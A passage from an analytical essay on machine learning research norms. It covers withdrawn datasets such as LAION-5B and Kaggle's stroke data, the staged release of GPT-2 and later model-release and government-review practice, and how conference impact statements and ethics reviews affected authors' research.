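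Luccioni and colleagues drew partly on journal retractions, which have a poor record of stopping citations. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched a database of retractions against an index of citations and found that a third of the citations to retracted papers came after the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher, in which retractions and warnings made little or no difference to how often others cited them, though one author's papers may not be typical. Stopping the use of a dataset should be easier, because researchers need the files to train a model, whereas they can cite a paper without opening it. A notice would therefore do more good if hosting sites also removed the copies.

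Luccioni and colleagues accept that some creators will avoid fully explaining why they withdrew a dataset, because the explanation could count against them in court. This might account for the notice on the website of MegaFace, another face dataset in their comparison, though they don't make that connection. According to the notice, the project had met its goals and maintaining the data was a burden. It apparently went up soon after the *New York Times* suggested that the dataset might violate an Illinois privacy law.

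### LAION-5B, where users faced legal danger

LAION-5B was a list of nearly 6 billion links to pictures on the web, each with its accompanying text. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained their model on parts of it.

In October 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M and reported finding pornography, images of rape and racist slurs. LAION did not withdraw the dataset. It later published a much larger one, LAION-5B, which included automatic scores for sexual content, and NeurIPS gave the paper about it an award.

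In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION took LAION-5B and the earlier LAION-400M offline that week. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after working with child protection organisations to identify and remove 2,236 links. It urged people to switch to the new version and offered data to help them remove the same links from their own derivative datasets.

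Legal risk seems to explain why LAION acted in 2023 and not in 2021. It received warnings about disturbing images both times, but the 2023 warning concerned images of child abuse, which many countries make it a crime to possess, even for people who obtained them through research. Users of the dataset were therefore at risk as well as LAION. A student with a copy of DukeMTMC had no comparable reason to delete it.

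The replacement must also have made the change easier, because LAION had removed fewer than one link in two million, so a model trained on the new list should perform about as well as one trained on the old. DukeMTMC had substitutes too, but many of its users wanted to compare their results with scores that earlier papers had reported on DukeMTMC, and no other dataset allowed that. *Beyond Real Faces* argues that computer-generated faces can now replace photographs for training face recognition. That would help developers who only need training material, though the programs that generate such faces usually learn from photographs of real people.

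A good substitute is probably not enough without some pressure to use it. Few developers have adopted the cleaned ImageNet, even though it is a close replacement for the original. Legal danger can lead to a quick and open withdrawal, as it did with LAION-5B, but there doesn't seem to be a count of how many researchers then switched to Re-LAION-5B. It is therefore unclear whether the replacement was adopted more widely than the cleaned ImageNet.

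Models trained on withdrawn datasets remained available. Stanford's report had advised developers to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face in August 2024, describing this as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, but other people soon put a copy back on the site. Regulators can require companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 enforcement action, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Ever to delete the models it had built from users' pictures, as Luccioni and colleagues note. None of the voluntary withdrawals went nearly as far.

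### Medical data on Kaggle

Two popular datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data, contain supposed patient records for predicting stroke and diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues could not establish where either dataset came from. Retraction Watch reported in May 2026, in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which would be strange in real hospital data.

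The researchers found 124 papers with models built on these tables in their preprint and 125 in the published version, according to ThePrint. Three of the models had probably reached clinical practice, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and two stroke risk calculators were still open to the public. Bad predictions from these models mainly endanger patients, whereas the face datasets mainly wronged the people in the pictures.

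Nobody withdrew these tables. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that they did not violate its terms of service, and that such data was for testing and development and should not serve as primary evidence for medical decisions. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used them, according to QUT (2026), the university of several of the researchers. When critics challenged one of these articles, an author had defended it by listing 25 others that used the same data.

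A related dispute shows again that a legal complaint can work much faster than criticism of the data. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, had told Kaggle that a collection of pictures of "stroke patients" was worthless. It included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and many of the other faces showed Bell's palsy, a different condition. Kaggle left it online. Barnett then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal, and the journal complained about copyright. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Kaggle had removed the collection by July. The page now shows only an error message and, like the DukeMTMC page in 2019, doesn't explain the removal.

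Removing a dataset from Kaggle doesn't stop people from copying it either. Kaggle had taken down a collection of children's faces, half of them labelled autistic, by May 2022, but its creator put the files on Google Drive and other users uploaded what looked like copies to Kaggle. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. The publisher Springer Nature searched its catalogue, planned 38 retractions and alerted other publishers. Retracting published papers goes further than the conference rules on withdrawn datasets, which apply to new submissions.

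The stroke table was still on Kaggle in July 2026. In a new preprint that month, researchers justified using it by saying it was "widely adopted", citing a count of more than 100 articles. They took that figure from Barnett's work on why nobody should trust the data.

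## Did holding back powerful models become normal practice?

Deleting a dataset achieves little once other people have copies, but the makers of a model can choose not to publish it. OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products to sell, tried this in 2019 with a text generator called GPT-2, but people could download comparable models within four to seven months. Several companies now keep their strongest models on their own computers and charge for access, while others publish powerful models for anyone to download. Withholding is therefore common among companies that sell access, but it has never become normal practice across the field.

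### The case for publishing everything

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) describes openness as a norm that early leaders of machine learning deliberately established so that others could evaluate each advance and build on it. Shevlane compares a project's code to a biologist's lab notebook. Other researchers can use the code to repeat the experiment and the trained model to check that it performs as reported.

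Sharing also saves a lot of money. Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated in 2019 that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, whereas adapting BERT, a language model that Google had published, to a question-answering task cost about $3. A student could therefore do useful work with a model that only a company could have built, but a spammer could use it too. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, a group made up largely of Oxford and Cambridge academics and OpenAI staff raised, but did not settle, the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons.

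### GPT-2, in four steps

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a text from 8 million web pages. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fairly plausible news story that included a biologist's name and university. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses of such a model. OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

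In May OpenAI announced a staged release, which would give people time to study each version before the next came out. The table lists model sizes in parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.

| 2019 | Version published | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI withholds the three larger versions |
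| May | 355 million | Selected partners get the two largest versions |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI publishes a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI also publishes a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about how they reached the decision. They had tried the model during 2018, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the US elections that November. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, tested it on fake news about Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become.

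Fear of misuse was only part of the reason. Cameron also wanted to break symbolically with the habit of publishing everything. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related system and mentioned generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, so they hurried to present the issue on their own terms first.

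OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research groups. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI wrote in August that the Cornell result, among others, made it more cautious. By November the Cornell researchers had scored each version's credibility out of 10. The largest got 6.91 and the next largest, which was already public, got 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the largest version.

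OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred was machine-written, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this was weak reassurance. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to see what people did with copies they had downloaded.

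### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they also complained that withholding the model made the work harder to replicate and verify. The digital rights group EFF objected that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before other researchers could, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI did have a use for publicity, since it was raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit that year. But the boastful tone of its warning is poor evidence of its motive because, as Shevlane points out, a laboratory can hardly warn that its model has a dangerous new ability without also appearing to claim credit for a breakthrough.

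A more substantial objection was that secrecy would hold back defences. Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, led the team that built Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could, with some changes, detect it. Zellers thought withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no defence when malicious groups built better ones. Shevlane doubts that detectors would be enough. Websites would have to run them on everything people posted, and later models might write text that no program could tell from a person's.

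CSET found that people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, even if the model was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Cameron told Shevlane that the field had to change its habits while doing so still seemed "a big joke", or it would not be ready when the change mattered.

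The lack of misuse in 2019 doesn't refute this argument, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous. But a rehearsal with a fairly harmless model can also lead people to ignore the next warning, and it can't show whether laboratories would hold back a model worth a lot of money.

### The student who changed his mind, and others who didn't

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had made a copy of the largest GPT-2 model and planned to publish it unless somebody convinced him not to. The project had taken about 200 hours and $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. OpenAI's staff called the next day and described how governments used disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing.

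Then Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, tried a different argument. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would do little direct harm, but said it mattered more that researchers get used to respecting each other's caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept the copy private. The copy turned out to be far weaker than OpenAI's model, so withholding it did little to prevent misuse, but Leahy gave up a good deal of attention by doing so.

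Several companies also held back models. Hugging Face said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk but followed its lead out of respect for colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the model itself. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as its biggest. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a model of that size. They had first wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. Google again supplied the computing, and according to Gokaslan its staff asked them to release the model quietly. Google wanted researchers to write papers about large models that ran on its chips, which competed with NVIDIA's.

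Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, and presented this as a way to bring in values from across society. Shevlane found that they had consulted only the Partnership's staff, who signed confidentiality agreements and did not recommend release. The staff had given Salesforce a set of questions about risk, but the company would not show Shevlane its answers.

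Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It delayed easy access to such a model by four to seven months, and several groups cooperated although nobody could force them to. The delay was short because the methods were already public and the computing power was affordable. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained a copy for under $10,000.

OpenAI has given more than one reason for publishing the last version of GPT-2. In November 2019 it wrote that it was completing its original plan as a test case. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) instead credited the lack of significant misuse. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. These reasons are compatible, but withholding the model would have protected very little by November, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI based its decision on its own findings.

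### GPT-3 stays on OpenAI's computers

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the model, but in June it began to let selected customers use it through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get a reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model: the API would bring in income, most people would have difficulty running so large a model, and OpenAI could control misuse. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and could cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam.

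This solved some of the problems with GPT-2. Researchers could study the model without having a copy that they might leak, although OpenAI at first admitted very few of the tens of thousands who applied to its academic programme. OpenAI could also learn from what customers did, and after two years it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Later it worked with Microsoft to cut off hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its newer models. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that the hackers could have kept using the models on their own machines if they had had the weights.

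GPT-3's size also gave OpenAI a longer lead. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to lead, set out to copy GPT-3, and in February 2022 it published a model about a ninth as large. Leahy now favored publication, so that researchers without much money could study how such models worked. In July 2022 an international project coordinated by Hugging Face released BLOOM, which matched GPT-3 in size. OpenAI had kept its lead over open models for about two years, several times longer than with GPT-2. The main reason was the cost of training, since researchers had not become noticeably more willing to hold back their models.

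### Safety or profit?

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the awkwardness of OpenAI planning to sell a text generator it had once withheld for fear of misuse. According to Shevlane, the interface began early in 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Staff then realised that it might make a product, and they had an incentive to find one because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. Blocking spammers and charging customers both require control over who can use the model, so we can't tell from the interface alone which motive mattered more.

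Cases where a laboratory had little to sell are more informative. Facebook kept its poker program Pluribus private, reportedly because players could have used it to cheat online. Google held back a chatbot in 2020, citing safety and bias. Concern for the companies' reputations may have influenced even these decisions, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the people involved.

A company that worries about misuse should be willing to lose money to prevent it, for example by turning away paying customers or delaying a finished product while a rival launches one. OpenAI's reviews of applications suggest some willingness, but a count of the customers it refused and the income it gave up would be much better evidence than its description of the policy. Internal messages from the time of a decision would also help, as Shevlane's interviews do for GPT-2.

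What a company withholds and for how long may also indicate whether it is motivated by safety or profit. A general account of how it trained a model may be valuable to competitors but of little use to a spammer, so keeping that secret looks commercial. Keeping an old model private does very little to protect the public if equally capable models are already free to download. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but has kept its flagship language models closed. Either motive could explain this pattern, since the flagship models were both the most capable and the most profitable.

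Since 2020, profit alone would have been reason enough for the companies to keep these models closed, so the fact that they have kept them closed is little evidence of how long they would withhold a model for safety if publishing it were more profitable.

### From GPT-4chan to open weights

In June 2022 the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than three million discussion threads from a part of the message board 4chan known for racism and other hate speech. Kilcher had also used it to post over 30,000 messages on 4chan without revealing that a machine wrote them. Vee (2022) notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce more such posts.

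Hugging Face hosted the model, and people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the company blocked access, Fortune (2022) reported. The block did not affect the copies people already had. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company would probably have discouraged the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked. Staff hurriedly built a feature that restricts who can download a model.

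Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a public letter condemning Kilcher, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The letter acknowledged that the field had no agreed norms for releasing such models. It also said there might be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, and focused its criticism on the bot's deceptive posts. The letter is therefore better evidence of a consensus against using a bot to deceive strangers than of a consensus against publishing weights.

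Kilcher asked critics for a concrete instance of harm. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticized the letter as an unnecessary pile-on against one independent researcher. That complaint has some merit, because the signatories risked nothing by condemning an individual, while many of them worked for companies whose release decisions could affect far more people.

Meta tried a middle course in February 2023, giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Vetting the applicants had not prevented the leak, since one recipient sharing the files was enough. That July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses.

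Many other companies publish weights. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI acknowledged that this lets academics examine how a model works inside and lets users adapt it or run it on their own devices. It also warned that anyone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI published two language models, called gpt-oss, after postponing them for more safety tests.

### Biologists promised safeguards but kept publishing

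Scientists who use AI to design proteins faced the same choice, with possibly worse consequences, because a tool that helps design a medicine might also help design a toxin. In March 2024, more than 90 of them signed public commitments to assess the risks of their systems and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The second commitment is more definite. It places the safeguard at the step where a computer design becomes a physical substance, so researchers can go on sharing their models.

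Few developers of biological AI models build safeguards into the models themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, surveyed 375 of these models and found safeguards in only 3%, or about 11. This doesn't show whether signatories broke the pledge, because some of the models came out before it or came from people who never signed it, and many may be harmless.

The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model published in 2025, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. They could then release the weights while limiting how well the model could handle those viruses. This is probably a better compromise than filtering the model's outputs, since users could switch a filter off, but skilled users can still train the model on the missing sequences.

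### The US government steps in

By 2026 developers were no longer alone in deciding whether to release a powerful model. Anthropic and OpenAI had let a US government centre test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The legal site Just Security stressed that the order described the framework as voluntary, and that the president could not have required licences without a law authorising them.

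Officials soon found another way to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic took both offline days after launching them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

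The officials' main worry was that such models could help hackers find flaws in software. On the day OpenAI announced its limits, the officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, who could use it to find and fix such flaws first. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that the stages were based on groups of users rather than model sizes. The stages were also much shorter. Both Anthropic models were back by 1 July, and OpenAI spoke of wider access to GPT-5.6 within weeks.

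Anthropic's withdrawal doesn't count as a correction, because a government order compelled it. OpenAI's decision is harder to classify. The company agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary. Apparently, Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government then acted without formal tests or an agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it acted for safety or to hurt the company.

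Published criteria would make that easier to judge. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the framework was voluntary only in name. Tech Policy Press warned against choosing which models to review by how much computing was used to train them, since further training can add abilities at little cost. It said officials should also test for dangerous abilities and consider how a company planned to release the model, including whether it would publish the weights.

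Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. One policy adviser told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. The review therefore applies to American companies that can still change who has access to their models, but not to open models, which nobody can recall.

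## Did asking authors to discuss harms change their research?

Some computer scientists wanted to influence research before there was a finished model to withhold. They proposed requiring authors to write about the harm their work might do, hoping that some would then build something different. NeurIPS adopted this requirement in 2020. Most authors complied, usually with a short paragraph, but there is little evidence that many changed their methods.

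### The 2018 proposal

Twelve computer scientists first proposed in a 2018 blog post that researchers should have to discuss the harms of their work. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, complained that researchers described the benefits and ignored the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects. They wanted reviewers to require a discussion of both. Researchers who automated part of a common job, for example, would have to discuss the effects on people who do that job and cite evidence. Reviewers could start with harms that the press had already covered widely.

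The proposal was fairly lenient toward papers likely to do more harm than good. Reviewers would ask the authors what policies or further research might make the benefits outweigh the harms. If nothing could, the conference should publish the paper anyway. Hecht and colleagues instead wanted researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects to find it harder to get a job or tenure, as plagiarists do. They were stricter about grants, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

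Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how others will use a technique, and replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to paste the same standard sentences into every paper, and thought even this would be better than silence. Asking authors to discuss harms could hardly fail by that standard, but Hecht and colleagues also predicted that it would lead researchers to change the technologies they create, which is much harder to achieve.

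### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS announced its requirement in early 2020. The section did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether the section was adequate but would not reject a paper because of the section alone. The instructions were brief and somewhat confusing. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out that the call for papers also warned of rejection on ethical grounds, so authors could not easily tell how much the section mattered.

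*AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words. Statements averaged 166 words in computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, and 223 in language processing, even without the GPT-3 paper.

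Authors opted out of discussing their work's impact in about 10% of the papers. They did so in 25% of theory papers but only 2% of papers on applications. NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip the discussion, but three quarters of theory papers still included some.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of those words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and noticed the same tendency. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others added a brief warning about misuse at the end. One team described the advantages of its learning method and then remarked that any such method might have military uses.

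Efficiency was the most common subject in those 300 statements, appearing in 30% of them. Many authors treated it as good in itself and did not explain what it would do for anyone outside the field. Bias or fairness came up in 24% and privacy in 19%, but effects on jobs came up in only 6%.

NeurIPS announced the new requirement when many projects were already well advanced, so authors had little chance to change their research in response. Nanayakkara and colleagues judged from the statements' wording that authors had mostly written them near the end of the work. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

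Scientists in other fields have struggled with the same task. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their work. Most listed smaller risks, such as laboratory accidents. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

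### From a required section to a checklist

The checklist that replaced the separate section in 2021 asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work, along with questions about matters such as reproducibility. Authors could answer "no", and Beygelzimer and colleagues promised that this would not be a ground for rejection. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for something else.

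Most authors then stopped discussing societal impact. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found such a discussion in only 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%. They had searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some. They read a dozen of the papers that their search had passed over and found no discussion, but a sample that small can't rule out many misses. Even if a fifth of the other papers had discussed the subject in different words, the total would be under half, compared with 90% the year before. The new competition for space probably explains part of the drop, but the drop still suggests that many authors had written about society in 2020 only because they had to.

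Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements from 2021 closely. NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss how to reduce any harms they identified, but only 11% of the statements proposed a way to do this. In five of them (2.2%), the authors had carried one out. One team, for example, had developed a more efficient method of calculation to limit the environmental impact of training large models, though it may have wanted such a method anyway.

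More often, authors treated the harm as someone else's responsibility. They warned of malicious users, told practitioners to take care, or left the question to future research. One team wrote that clustering methods in general have potential fairness and privacy problems, and that it did not expect its own method to add new ones. Adding no new problems may be true of nearly every paper in a field, even a field that is doing a lot of damage.

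The main conferences still ask for different things in 2026. NeurIPS requires the checklist, and under its guidelines the chairs reject papers without one before review. NeurIPS still tells reviewers in its handbook that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject. ICML still has a place for an impact statement outside its eight-page limit. In its guidance on ethics flags, it also asks authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the statement. At ICLR, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 1,100 submissions in 2026, about ten times as many as in 2022, though the conference also grew.

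### Who flags a paper, and who decides

In 2020 NeurIPS sent papers with ethics flags to ethics advisers only if their technical reviews were strong. Of the 13 papers sent, it rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. The seven presumably included the two papers that had to drop DukeMTMC. According to an account of the four rejections on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part in the assessment.

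The next year NeurIPS extended ethics review to every flagged paper, regardless of its technical reviews. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), two ethics reviewers with relevant expertise normally commented on each paper. The area chair considered their comments along with the technical reviews, and the program chairs and ethics chairs decided the few serious cases together.

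Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers on ethical grounds, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, because the chairs thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. Bengio and colleagues wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", which helps explain why there were so few rejections.

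A conference has the most influence over authors when it accepts a paper conditionally, because they are close to publication and the chairs can check the final version. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), from the language processing conference NAACL, reports that six of seven conditionally accepted papers were finally accepted. For most of the seven, the conditions were to clarify or discuss how the authors had collected data or protected human subjects. Authors could often meet such conditions without redoing any research.

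Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also mostly asked for more text. Liu and colleagues read 96 of their reviews, covering 50 papers from 2021. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and only six recommended removing anything, such as experiments that predicted whether a face was attractive. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions. The sample probably makes authors look more cooperative than they were, because it leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews were not public.

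Whether a paper gets flagged also depends heavily on who reviews it. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Going by the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both saw no problem about 35% of the time and they disagreed another 26% of the time. Some technical reviewers flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Technical reviewers also missed papers that used withdrawn datasets, and the program chairs found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names.

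The following year brought similar problems. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main part of the conference, 103 had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). The share of submissions flagged then fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which the organisers took as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously (NeurIPS, 2023). This is weak evidence, because NeurIPS had also changed the form so that reviewers of main-track papers had to name a specific concern, which may have discouraged careless flags.

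### What authors did after rejection

After a conference rejects a paper, the authors can submit it to another, where the reviewers may never hear about the flag. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors do in this situation in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They chose ICLR because it is the only one of the three big conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

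They searched the reviews of 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched an index of academic work for later public versions of those papers. A program suggested matches based on titles, authors and abstracts, and the researchers read the best 601 pairs. They judged 446 to be resubmissions. For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

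| What changed in relation to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Procedures include consent, oversight and access to data, while methods include the data, models and experiments themselves. Authors had changed procedures or methods in 76 papers, for example by removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or obtaining approval from an ethics board. In the other 370 papers (83%), they had changed at most how they described the work.

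Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern and the others had discussed technical matters, so an author who wanted a better score had more to gain from answering the technical criticism.

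Only three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to an interview. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers". Another rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results largely unchanged. The third cut the disputed part and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, but saw the central criticism as a matter of presentation. Three volunteers can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest why large revisions may have little to do with ethics.

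### Could the true share be much higher?

The 83% applies only to the resubmissions that Nishi and colleagues found. They could not trace the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be a larger effect than any change of method. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such cases.

The flag could have affected anywhere from about 4% to about 80% of the 1,857 papers, depending on what happened to the 1,411 that are missing. The lower figure, 76 ÷ 1,857, counts only the known cases and assumes that the flag had no effect on any missing paper. The higher figure, (76 + 1,411) ÷ 1,857, assumes that every missing paper was changed or abandoned because of the flag. Even the lower figure assumes that the flags caused all 76 known changes, which comparing two versions of a paper cannot establish.

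The true figure is probably much closer to 4% than to 80%, because papers disappear for many other reasons, such as authors giving up on weak results or changing jobs. Nearly half of the flags came from 2026, so many authors had little time to publish a new version. NeurIPS and ICML also keep rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them, so a paper that was rejected again could easily stay private. However, the search relied on similarities between the old and new versions, so it would have been most likely to miss the papers that had changed the most.

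A comparison with unflagged papers would narrow the range. About 24% of the flagged papers reappeared. If 30% of unflagged papers with similar technical scores reappeared over the same period, the flags might account for the 6-percentage-point difference, or about 111 abandoned papers, and the share affected would be about 10%. If both groups reappeared at the same rate, there would be little reason to think that flags made authors abandon their papers. NeurIPS and ICML could also check their private records for the missing papers, and researchers could survey authors about why they dropped a project, if enough of them replied.

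Some of the flags were probably mistaken, which is another reason not to read the 83% as a failure rate. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no real problem in 35% of the papers they reviewed. If the same share of the traced papers had no real problem, and their authors rightly changed nothing, the 76 changed papers would be about 26% of those that needed a change, instead of 17%. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes before publication. Even with these adjustments, most authors whose papers had a real problem would still have left their methods alone.

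### Awareness without new methods

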